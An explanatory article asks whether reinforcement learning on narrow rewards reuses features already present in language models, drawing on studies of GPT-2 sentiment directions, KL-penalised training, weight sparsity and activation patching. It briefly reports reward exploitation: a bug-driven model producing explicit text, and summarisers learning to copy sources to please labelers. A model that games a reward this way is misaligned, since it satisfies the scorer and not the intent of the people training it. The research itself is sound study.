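# Does reinforcement learning on a narrow reward reuse features a language model already has?

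## What is the question, and which ideas does it rest on?

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict a very large body of writing (pretraining), then train it further so that its output has properties they want. Reinforcement learning is one method for this further training. The model writes a text, a scoring rule gives the text a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward texts more likely. A reward is narrow when it depends on one limited property of the text, such as its sentiment, rhyme or format. A narrow reward's effect inside the model is harder to establish than its effect on the output, which is usually easy to see.

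A small example uses GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019. Romero, in *GPT2-IMDB-neg (LM + RL)*, took a freely available version that writes film reviews and rewarded it for negative ones, as scored by a second model that rates sentiment. Training took 100 steps and 25,600 sample texts. Before training, the model continued "This movie is a fine" with "attempt as far as live action is concerned". Afterwards the continuation began "example of how bad Hollywood", and the sentiment rating had dropped from 2.1 to −3.3. EleutherAI, a research group, ran the same kind of training and found that "bad" replaced "good" after the prompt "This movie was really", and that many other negative words also became more likely.

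The change has two possible explanations. Training may have raised the probability of individual words, such as "bad" and "awful", that earned reward when the model happened to produce them. Or GPT-2 may already have had a feature that represents how favourable a passage is, and training may have pushed that feature toward its negative end. The second explanation is reuse, in which training increases reward by changing when or how strongly the base model's existing features act. The two explanations predict different behaviour on texts unlike those used in training. A model that learned individual words should change little where those words do not fit, whereas a model whose sentiment feature shifted should also write disparaging sentences of kinds that were never scored in training.

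### Tokens, activations and features

GPT-2 represents text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Pretraining runs the model on existing text and slightly changes its weights (the many millions of numbers inside it) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nobody labels which passages are cheerful or which lines rhyme, so if the model comes to represent such things, it does so because they help it predict the next token.

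A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called its activations. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and each list contains 768 numbers. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents in these activations, usually as a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers of the same length. A token's activations lie further along the direction when the property is more strongly present.

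A language model can learn a feature for sentiment without any reward. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an older type of network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character. One of the network's 4,096 internal units tracked sentiment. Using that unit's value alone, film reviews could be classified as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network wrote reviews with the matching sentiment, though the negative ones still contained an occasional favourable sentence.

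In GPT-2 the same property shows up as a direction spread over many units, as Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). One of their methods is a subtraction:

direction = (average activations on positive words) − (average activations on negative words)

Four other methods gave similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical and a random direction scored below 0.03. A direction that correlates with sentiment might still have no effect on the model's output, so the researchers also changed the models' activations as they ran. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations. When Tigges and colleagues steered GPT-2 toward the negative end after the opening of a glowing review, the continuations grew steadily more hostile and stayed mostly coherent. Ablation removes a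 feature or component to see what depends on it. Removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76% of the above-chance accuracy on a test of classifying film reviews. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. For example, a researcher stores the activations for "This movie was great", runs the model on "This movie was terrible", and overwrites chosen parts with the stored values. If the prediction flips, those parts held the information that made the two predictions differ. Activations can also be copied between models, for instance from a GPT-2 trained with reinforcement learning into the original.

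All of this requires someone to decide beforehand which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder removes that requirement by using a separate network to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that gives every dictionary entry a score, keeps only the highest few, and adds up the corresponding directions in proportion to their scores. The network is trained to bring that sum close to the original activations. People or other language models then name an entry based on the texts where it is active, though the name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

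Treating each property as a single direction is also a simplification, even for sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) produced 3,536 texts about 221 events, giving each event a good and a bad outcome and varying the text across four tones and four kinds of audience. In three newer models, the average difference between the representations of good and bad versions pointed in almost the same direction whatever the tone or audience, with median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98. But for an individual pair of texts, that shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Part of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience. A model that reuses what looks like one sentiment feature may therefore be reusing several related ones, and an experiment that tracks a single direction could miss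 some of them.

### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning starts from a base model, which here means the model before any training on the reward. In the film-review case, the base model is GPT-2 after its extra training on reviews. The model being trained is the policy, a probability distribution over texts given a prompt, and it starts out identical to the base model. In each round, the policy continues a batch of prompts, the scoring rule rates each continuation, and the training procedure changes the weights to make higher-rated continuations more probable. The updated policy then generates the next batch of continuations.

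In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies examples and the model learns to imitate them token by token, as in pretraining. The examples can therefore contain text the model would hardly ever have written. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback only on text it generated itself.

Narrow rewards are easy to write down. For negative sentiment, EleutherAI used the probability, according to a classifier, that a review is negative. For rhyme, *LyriCAR* (2025), a system for translating song lyrics, compares each line with the next and averages the similarity:

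Rhyme(S) = 1/(N−1) · Σ sim(σᵢ, σᵢ₊₁)

Here N is the number of lines and σᵢ is the rhyme of line i. This score is narrow, but the system's total reward is broader because it combines this score with three others. A rule for answer format can give a reward of 1 when the answer to a maths problem is inside a prescribed pair of tags and 0 otherwise.

OpenAI's researchers applied the method to style in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave a GPT-2 with 774 million weights short excerpts from novels and had it write 24 more tokens. Hired labelers saw four continuations at a time and picked the most "positive and happy" one or, in a separate task, the most "vividly descriptive" one. The researchers fitted a reward model to about 5,000 such choices, and then trained the policy against it on two million sampled continuations. The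 policy's reward had a second term:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the excerpt, y the continuation, r the reward model's score, π the policy and ρ the base model. The logarithm is large when the policy gives a text a much higher probability than the base model does, and β sets how heavily this is penalised. The logarithm's average over the policy's own texts is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the base model's. Without this penalty, a policy tends to drift into gibberish that scores well. Ziegler and colleagues held the divergence at 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. Ten nats means that a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the base model, a large change for a passage of 24 tokens.

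Labelers preferred the trained model to the base model 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Using 10,000 or 20,000 comparisons brought no clear gain over 5,000. The labels were also noisy. On sentiment, the researchers chose the same continuation as the labelers only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a link between the small amount of data needed and the 2017 discovery that a pretrained network can classify sentiment from very few examples. This is an early hint of reuse, but it applies most directly to the reward model, which began as a copy of the language model and was the only part trained on the 5,000 comparisons. The policy had two million attempts to learn from, so we can't infer much from its success about whether it also reused existing features.

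A bug in the same project in effect reversed the film-review experiment. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model still wrote natural language but optimised for negative sentiment. Because the instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote only such text. A reward for "sentiment" thus covers whatever the scoring rule responds to, which the label may not fully describe.

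### Old or new, surface or linguistic

Asking whether GPT-2 learned to emit words like "bad" or strengthened a feature it already had mixes two distinctions. The first is whether the feature that earns the reward already exists in the base model or training has to build it. The second is whether that feature represents a surface pattern or a linguistic one. A surface pattern, such as a given word, a length or shared final letters, can be read from the string itself, while recognizing a linguistic pattern requires knowledge of the language.

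Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give examples of surface and linguistic features in *Learning Which Features Matter*. Whether "the" comes before "a" in a sentence is a surface feature, and so is whether the sentence is in title case. Whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form is a linguistic feature. The main verb has that form in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not in "Cats who are eating mice purr". Both sentences contain a word ending in "-ing", so a search for those three letters cannot tell them apart. The experiments used RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in missing words, and found that even versions with little pretraining represented both surface features and linguistic features like this one. A feature can therefore be surface or linguistic whether or not the model already has it, which gives four cases.

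When a reward depends on answer format, a model probably earns it by using surface features it already has. Du, Tang and colleagues studied a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, during reinforcement learning on maths problems. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the delimiters of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Features tied to the content of the problems, such as units and the things mentioned, grew weaker. Adding the strengthened directions to the base model made it put its answers in the required wrapper far more often, so the base model could already act on them. A model trained on web pages and textbooks has already processed a huge number of line breaks and brackets. Using such surface features still counts as reuse, so evidence of a surface pattern is not by itself evidence against reuse.

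Sentiment is the standard example of a linguistic feature that a model has before later training. Evidence from negation suggests that this feature is more than a word list. In the sentence "You never fail", GPT-2's activations for "fail" start on the negative side of the sentiment direction and cross to the positive side within a few layers. Tigges and colleagues tried 27 negated phrases, and between 78% and 100% crossed over, depending on the method used to find the direction. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model from Anthropic. They changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller for back pain, and the readings on the emotion directions changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. They also compared the model before and after all of its later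 training. The pattern of emotion readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally charged ones, with "brooding" and "reflective" up and "playful" and "exuberant" down. The model seems to have kept its old features but changed how strongly they activate. However, the later training mixed many methods and aims, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a narrow reward.

Rhyme, like sentiment, is probably a feature that language models have before reinforcement learning, though the evidence doesn't fully separate rhyme from spelling. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, most of them both as pretrained and after training to follow instructions. They averaged the activations at the end of lines that rhyme with, say, "sick", subtracted the average for another rhyme, and used the difference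 to steer the model at a single token before the second line of a couplet. One model then ended its line with "light" instead of "sing", and the words before it changed too. The pretrained models therefore represented the coming rhyme, although no one had rewarded them for rhyming. But words in the study's rhyme families tend to share the spelling of their endings as well as the sound, so the steering direction could follow either. Only pairs like "night" and "kite", which rhyme but are spelled differently, or "cough" and "though", which share letters but don't rhyme, would show which one it follows.

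Existing examples of new features are harder to find. For a new surface feature, suppose a model is rewarded for sentences whose number of letters is a multiple of seven. A reader can check this by counting, but the model receives tokens, which hide the letters, and ordinary prediction gives it no reason to keep such a count. Warstadt and colleagues point out that even some of their simple surface properties are not trivial for a model that reads fragments of words. To get the reward across varied sentences, a policy would have to develop this count. But it could also find one sentence of the right length and repeat it, which would need no new feature, so the reward alone does not determine whether a new feature develops.

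Whether a linguistic feature is new depends on the base model, so the same reward could reuse the feature in one model and build it in another. Warstadt and colleagues tested whether models could learn to recognise sentences that contain a pair of antonyms, such as "little" and "big". Only the standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, could learn the task from unambiguous examples. Models pretrained on a billion words or fewer could not. If a text generator as weak as those smaller models were rewarded for using antonyms together, it would presumably have to learn the relation first or fall back on a few memorised pairs. However, failure to learn a task is only indirect evidence that a feature is missing.

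Trial and error fits all four cases because it is how reinforcement learning searches. The policy produces texts, and those that score better become more likely. This doesn't settle what the weight changes act on. They can strengthen the path from an existing feature to the output as readily as they can promote a single word. Copying in the 2019 study shows how much the search can amplify an existing habit. Ziegler and colleagues also rewarded GPT-2 for good summaries, and OpenAI reported that the share of sentences with no exact match in the source fell from 96% to 29% on Reddit posts and from 92% to 2.5% on news articles. Their first explanation was that the base model occasionally copied, that its copied sentences were accurate, and that labelers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. They added that hurried labelers may have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Under either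 explanation, the policy arrived at copying by trial and error among things it could already do.

Finding out which case a given reward produces requires examining the trained model's internals. Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a public list of research projects from around the turn of 2022–23, includes this task. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computations inside neural networks, and Nanda is a co-author of both the GPT-2 sentiment study and the rhyme study. Problem 8.13 on the list proposes training a toy model, perhaps of one or two layers, on a simple task with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and then trying to interpret it. Since human judgements are expensive, Nanda suggested using a larger language model to supply them. He warned that the training alone could be a slog. EleutherAI's film-review analysis refers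 readers to the same list, and used the 12-layer GPT-2 with a ready-made classifier in place of human judges.

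## How does a reward change what a model computes?

Training on a reward changes a model's weights, so whether it reuses a feature depends on which weights change and by how much. In a single training step, the policy gradient determines both.

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes the text y after a given prompt, and r(y) the reward for that text. The average reward is

J = Σ π(y) r(y)

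where the sum runs over all possible texts. Each step moves the weights a little in the direction in which J rises fastest, which is the gradient of J, written ∇J. The weights affect the probabilities but not the rewards, so ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y). No computer could go through every possible text. However, the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and so

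∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

This is an average over the policy's own texts, so a sample is enough to estimate it. For each text in a batch, the training procedure computes the weight changes that would make the text more probable and applies them in proportion to the reward. Most trainers first subtract a typical reward from each r(y), which makes the estimate less noisy. The difference is called the advantage, and texts with a negative advantage become less probable.

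The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so every token in a film review gets the same advantage. If a review that begins "The plot is awful" scores well, the training step makes "The" more likely along with "awful". Training distinguishes the two words only over many reviews, because "The" also opens reviews that score badly, so the changes to its probability largely cancel.

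### One feature and two words

Suppose GPT-2 has written "This movie was" and only two continuations exist: "awful", with a reward of 1, and "fine", with a reward of 0. One feature, for instance negative sentiment, has activation f at this point, and a weight w connects it to the output. The score of "awful" relative to "fine" is z = wf + c, where c stands for everything else that affects the choice. The probability of "awful" is p = 1/(1 + e^−z), and since only "awful" earns anything, p is also the average reward. A small increase in w raises z at the rate f, and a small increase in z raises p at the rate p(1 − p). The gradient is therefore

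dJ/dw = p(1 − p) f

With p = 0.3 and f = 2, this comes to 0.42. If "awful" is rare at the start (p = 0.001), the same feature gives only 0.002. If the feature is inactive here (f = 0), the gradient is zero for any p, and the step does not change w.

Because of the factor f, the weight on a feature changes faster when the feature is more active. Suppose two features with activations of 2 and 0.5 feed the same choice. The weight on the stronger feature changes four times as fast. A feature's effect on the score is its weight times its activation, so the stronger feature contributes sixteen times as much to the change in the score as the weaker one. This is the simplest reason to expect reuse. If pretraining has left a sentiment feature strongly active wherever the text calls for an opinion, most of the change in the score comes through that feature.

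A feature gains weight when its activity correlates with reward across the batch, so high activation alone is not enough. If the feature is equally active after another prompt, where "fine" is the rewarded word, the gradient there is −0.42 and cancels the gradient from the first example. A general preference for the word "awful" can also grow. The gradient for the constant c is p(1 − p), or 0.21 in the first example, and raising c makes "awful" more likely whatever the sentiment of the passage. The same training step therefore strengthens both the feature and the preference for the word, so we cannot determine from the policy gradient alone which explanation of the film-review result is right.

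The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model writes the rewarded word half the time, and it is zero when the model always or never writes it. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the rewards of the texts written for it hardly vary, even if all of them are low. Most trainers use the Adam optimiser, which can enlarge the steps when gradients are small. But it rescales the combined gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with nearly constant reward still contribute very little compared with the others.

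So far f has been a fixed number. In a real model the earlier layers compute it, and the reward changes their weights as well. Let f = uh, where h is an activation in an earlier layer and u is the weight between them. Then

dJ/du = p(1 − p) wh

This expression does not contain f. Suppose p = 0.3, w = 0.5 and h = 2, and u starts at zero, so the feature is inactive. The gradient for u is still 0.21. Training can therefore activate a feature that was inactive after this prompt, provided the feature already influences the output and at least one of its inputs is active. That counts as reuse, because the feature already existed and training changed when it acts. But small changes to many such weights can also create a new feature, by making a unit respond to a combination of inputs that nothing in the base model responded to. When w and f are both zero, the gradients for u and w are also zero.

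### What the policy never writes

These formulas average over everything the policy might write, whereas a real training step uses a handful of texts. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the policy writes a group of texts for each prompt. The advantage of each text is

A = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If every text in the group earns the same reward, all the differences are zero and the group gives no signal. When the rewarded behaviour has a probability of 0.3, a group of eight samples has a 94% chance of containing at least one example. At a probability of 0.001, the chance is 0.8% (1 − 0.999⁸).

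A rare success has a large effect on training when it does occur. If one text in a group of eight is rewarded, its advantage is about 2.6, against −0.4 for each of the others. A few early successes can therefore make a rare behaviour common enough to appear regularly in later groups. Partial credit for near misses can also overcome a low starting probability. But if the reward is all-or-nothing and no sample earns it, the policy may stay where it began, even if the base model has a good feature for the property.

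### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL penalty introduced with the 2019 style experiments changes where training should end up. With ρ for the base model and β for the strength of the penalty, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / ρ(y)]

Now multiply each text's base probability by exp(r/β), and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

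With this definition, the quantity to maximise equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat this as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the rewards come from human preferences or automatic checks.

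Suppose 10% of the base model's reviews are negative, and each negative review gets a reward of 1 while all others get 0. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each negative review, relative to the others, by e², or about 7.4, so negative reviews make up 45% of its output. With β = 0.2, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, and the share is 94%. Training may not reach this optimum. If the rewarded text started at 0.1% of the output, its optimal share with β = 0.2 would be 13%, but training could reach that share only if the policy sampled such text often enough to learn from it.

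The best policy multiplies the probability of every text with the same reward by the same factor, so those texts keep their relative odds. If 6% of the base model's reviews are blunt insults and 4% are understated disparagement, and all earn the same reward, the best policy still writes them in a ratio of 3 to 2. A policy that puts "awful" in every review has departed from that optimum, unless the rewards were unequal, as they often are. Under EleutherAI's classifier-based reward, with β = 0.2, the factor for a review rated 0.99 is about 1.6 times the factor for one rated 0.90.

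Without a penalty, training need not preserve these odds. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified policy that when two options are equally rewarded, the more probable one's lead grows throughout training. The research group Geodesic gives a short derivation in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. If each option has its own score, the gradient for that score is the option's probability times its advantage. Two options with equal rewards have equal advantages, so the more probable one gets the larger update. For the two kinds of negative review, this rule increases a ratio of 1.5 to about 4.4 when 90% of the output is negative, and to about 12 at 99%.

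Sampling makes the outcome of training partly random. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started evenly split between two equally good options drifted toward one or the other depending on the first few samples, and small batches with large steps made the final results vary more. A language model is more complicated than these simulations because its texts share weights, so promoting one insult also promotes others like it. Still, a policy that repeats a few hostile phrases may have started from a broad sentiment feature and narrowed its output simply because some phrases were more common.

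### Same reward, different mechanism

Even a complete description of a policy's output would not determine how the model computes it. Two sets of weights can use different features but give every text the same probability, in which case they earn the same reward and incur the same KL penalty. Training data leave even more possibilities, because they cover only some prompts. If all the prompts are about films, for example, a model can earn the same reward by using a general sentiment feature or by relying on a set of film-review phrases.

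Geodesic modelled this situation with two internal strategies that behave identically on the training task but differently elsewhere. It simulated three training runs that differed only in how common each strategy was at the start. The training curves were indistinguishable, but only the run where the preferred strategy started out more common than the other behaved well on other tasks.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a real model with this property. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small model from Google, on 1,500 example answers to multiple-choice science questions. Half the answers began "I am Alice" and half "I am Bob". Alice answered correctly when the prompt was labeled "Distribution: A" and refused when it was labeled B, while Bob did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time. They then ran reinforcement learning only on prompts labeled A,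 rewarding correct answers whichever name the model used.

The model came to call itself Alice nearly every time. On the same questions, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. The original Gemma scored 65%, so the model had learned which of two existing ways of answering to use, rather than any science. The effect appeared across five random seeds and in three other models. It shows that reinforcement learning can work by selection, but Barzdukas and colleagues put the two ways of answering into the model themselves and tracked them through the names in the output, not through the model's activations. In an ordinary base model, nobody knows beforehand which alternatives exist, and the output doesn't name them.

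### How far the outputs move

If reward training mostly selects among things the base model already does, it should change the output distribution less than training on outside examples. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with about 3 billion weights. They trained dozens of copies on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning and others by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, the GRPO copies had a smaller KL divergence from the original model, and their scores on six unrelated benchmarks were almost unchanged. The supervised fine-tuned copies scored lower on those benchmarks than before training, with the largest drops after training on mathematics.

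The KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. In a small image-recognition experiment, a quadratic function of the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. In the language models, a quadratic function explained 71%. This divergence is averaged over the base model's outputs, whereas the KL penalty above is averaged over the policy's. In the image experiment, the divergence averaged over the policy's outputs predicted forgetting nearly as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

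GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it trains on the model's own texts (on-policy data) and makes failed texts less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences by testing all four combinations on the chemistry questions. Both methods that used the model's own texts changed the model little, even the one that ignored failures, while both that used outside texts changed it more. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the smaller loss of old abilities to on-policy data rather than the KL penalty. In that study, supervised training on examples drawn once from the starting model was not enough, but refreshing the examples at every pass through the data gave much of the benefit.

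Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a proof that, with an all-or-nothing reward, policy-gradient training converges to the successful policy closest to the base model in KL divergence. For the film reviews, that policy would write only negative reviews, in their original proportions, at a divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats. The proof differs from the result that the likelier option pulls ahead because it treats training as alternating between complete reweightings and refits. The result about odds follows ordinary small gradient steps, which drift away from the closest policy. The image experiment also suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't reach the closest policy, since the network forgot even less when the researchers worked out the closest successful distribution by hand and used it for supervised training. So reinforcement learning stays close to the base model compared with typical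 supervised fine-tuning, but not necessarily as close as possible.

A small KL divergence is also weak evidence about the underlying features. Shenfeld and colleagues measured activations as well as outputs, and found that the internal representations drifted during training. The size of this drift predicted forgetting much less well than the KL divergence did.

### How many weights change

The first studies of weights seemed to give stronger evidence that reinforcement learning adjusts a model only lightly. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reward or preference training. The seven training algorithms left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changed weights lay in almost every layer. When the researchers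 repeated two of the training runs and let only those weights change, they got nearly the same model, with equal or slightly better test scores.

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Training software commonly runs models in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a change must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to register in this format. For a weight of 0.02 that is about 0.00008, while a typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. Across five models, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% had the same bfloat16 value afterwards. The software usually also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes add up, so more of the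 bfloat16 values change as training continues. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports such a gradual fall in sparsity. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a 32-bit format, the sparsity vanished and performance stayed the same.

Rounding may not fully explain why so many weights appear unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a stricter test for unchanged weights and still found 36% to 92% unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity, as expected if rounding caused it. But in five models trained from the same starting point with different data and methods, the visible changes overlapped more than expected by chance. For one set of weights in a middle layer, the overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 by chance, on a scale where 1 means identical. Zhu and colleagues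 conclude that the pretrained model's structure steers where changes occur. That is consistent with reuse of existing features, but also with new features forming where the existing weights make them easy to form.

The changes also span many directions. A layer's weights form matrices, and the rank of a change to a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it alters the layer's output. Mukherjee and colleagues found ranks above 99% of the maximum, so the updates were sparse but nearly full-rank. Rank, however, counts tiny components the same as large ones. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest component of each matrix's change, scaled it up to the size of the full change and added it to the base model. This recovered on average 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance.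 The same operation did not work for supervised fine-tuning, where the total changes were 10 to 100 times larger.

A single component of this kind measures how far the incoming activations lie along one direction and adds a proportional amount of another direction to the output, similar to the weight w in the two-word example. This calculation doesn't show that training has connected an old feature to a new use, because the incoming direction may be a mixture of many of the base model's features, or a direction that meant nothing before training.

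The size of an update is weak evidence about whether it reuses existing features. In the smallest GPT-2, one hidden unit has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, so building a detector from scratch in that unit means changing about 1,500 of the model's 124 million weights. An update that touched only 5% of the weights could build about 4,000 new detectors. The individual changes can also be tiny. If a unit's inputs all have size 1 and each incoming weight moves by 0.001 in the direction of its input's sign, the unit's total input changes by 0.77. Conversely, a large and dense update might only amplify existing features.

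### Which tokens change

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on mathematics, one with GRPO and the other with DAPO, a variant with no KL penalty and looser limits on how much a token's probability can rise in one step. They had the trained models solve competition problems, then compared the probabilities that the base and trained models gave to every possible next token at each position. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 98% of positions under GRPO and more than 83% under DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed the probabilities at far more positions.

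The few shifted tokens accounted for the improvement. The base model solved about 8% of the 2024 problems and the GRPO model about 25%. When the base model wrote the answers but the GRPO model chose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly, replacing about 38 tokens per answer raised accuracy to 25%. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the GRPO model's answers lowered accuracy back to 8%. Matching the stronger DAPO model, which solved about 44%, took 280 replacements, still under 8% of the tokens.

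At the positions that shifted, the trained model's top token was usually already likely under the base model. It was among the base model's top three tokens more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under GRPO. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of GRPO's did. This fits the factor p(1 − p), which gives tokens of middling probability the strongest push. DAPO sometimes overturned confident predictions, and Meng and colleagues do not rule out that these rare cases contribute to its better results.

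Likely tokens can still add up to a text the base model would almost never write. Twenty choices with a base probability of 0.3 each have a joint probability of about 3 in 100 billion. A choice between likely tokens can also depend on a new feature. Under a reward for letter counts divisible by seven, a policy could learn to count letters from scratch and use the count to choose between "film" and "movie", which have similar probabilities under the base model. Its outputs would change at only a few positions, and always to plausible words, even though the letter-counting feature was entirely new.

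## What changed inside small models rewarded for sentiment?

In 2023 and 2024, a few researchers trained small language models on a sentiment reward and compared their weights and activations with those of the same models before training. These studies were the first to examine the internals of such models directly, and most of the models had fewer than 200 million weights. Later work on a related kind of training, in models of up to 8 billion weights, has corrected some of their conclusions.

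### Which parts carried the change

Curt Tigges, a lead author of the study of GPT-2's sentiment direction, wrote EleutherAI's 2023 film-review analysis. It focuses on how likely the model is to continue the prompt "This movie was really" with "bad" or "good". A language model computes its next-token probabilities from scores called logits, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The logit for "bad" minus the logit for "good" was −0.09 before the reward training and 2.02 after it, so "bad" went from slightly less likely than "good" to about 7.5 times as likely.

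The training software froze all but the last two of GPT-2's 12 layers by default, so only those two, numbered 10 and 11, could change. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network of 3,072 units, which then processes each token separately. Tigges measured how much each of these parts added to the gap between "bad" and "good". The feed-forward network in layer 10 had by far the largest influence. Heads 4 and 9 in that layer differed more between the original and trained models than its other heads did.

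A part of the model can contribute a lot without being the source of the change, because it may only pass on what another part has done. Tigges tested for this with activation patching, overwriting chosen parts of the original model's activations with the trained model's activations on the same prompt. If "bad" becomes more likely relative to "good", the overwritten parts carry some of the effect of training. When Tigges overwrote the outputs of heads 4 and 9 in layer 10 together, the original model switched its answer from "good" to "bad". The post's closing summary puts head 9 in layer 11, probably by mistake, since the main text and the patching test both put it in layer 10.

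The switch is less impressive than it sounds because the original model was almost undecided. A patch had to supply only about 4% of the total change (0.09 out of 2.10) for "bad" to overtake "good". When Tigges patched heads one at a time, the largest effects came from layer 11, especially its head 10, so training affected more than the two heads in layer 10. When token positions were patched one at a time, the fourth and last word, "really", mattered most, as expected, since a model predicts the next token from its activations at the last one.

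Freezing ten layers also built some reuse into the experiment. Those layers computed the same activations before and after training, so anything the last two layers took from them was already represented in the base model. New features could still form in the 6,144 units of the two trainable layers. Tigges did not check whether the changed heads push activations along GPT-2's sentiment direction, which would have been more direct evidence of reuse.

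The analysis is also limited because it covers only one prompt, "This movie was really". Tigges and colleagues found that GPT-2 completes short film reviews using a circuit of nine attention heads. Some of them collect sentiment from words such as "horrible" and store it at the word "movie", where later heads read it. The prompt contains no such word, so the trained heads had no earlier opinion to read and presumably responded to signs that one was about to follow. At such a point, a general preference for negative words and a shift in the sentiment feature would look the same. Prompts that already express praise or contempt might separate the two.

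Some of the base model's features for opinions about films may come from its extra training on reviews, so the result is weaker evidence of what ordinary pretraining provides.

### Old vectors, new activity

In *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, Anand and Getzen (2024) trained every layer of a GPT-2 model already tuned on film reviews. They rewarded it for writing positive reviews, as scored by a separate classifier, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. On held-out prompts, the average sentiment score rose from 0.27 to 0.80.

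To see what had happened to the model's negativity, Anand and Getzen examined individual units in its feed-forward networks. When a unit is active, it adds a fixed vector, its outgoing weights, to the token's activations, which makes some next words more likely and others less. They trained a simple classifier to separate negative from positive reviews by their activations, then looked for units whose vectors pointed most nearly in the classifier's negative direction. One such unit in layer 8 promotes "bad", "horrendous" and "problematic", and one in layer 7 promotes "useless", "mediocre" and "worthless".

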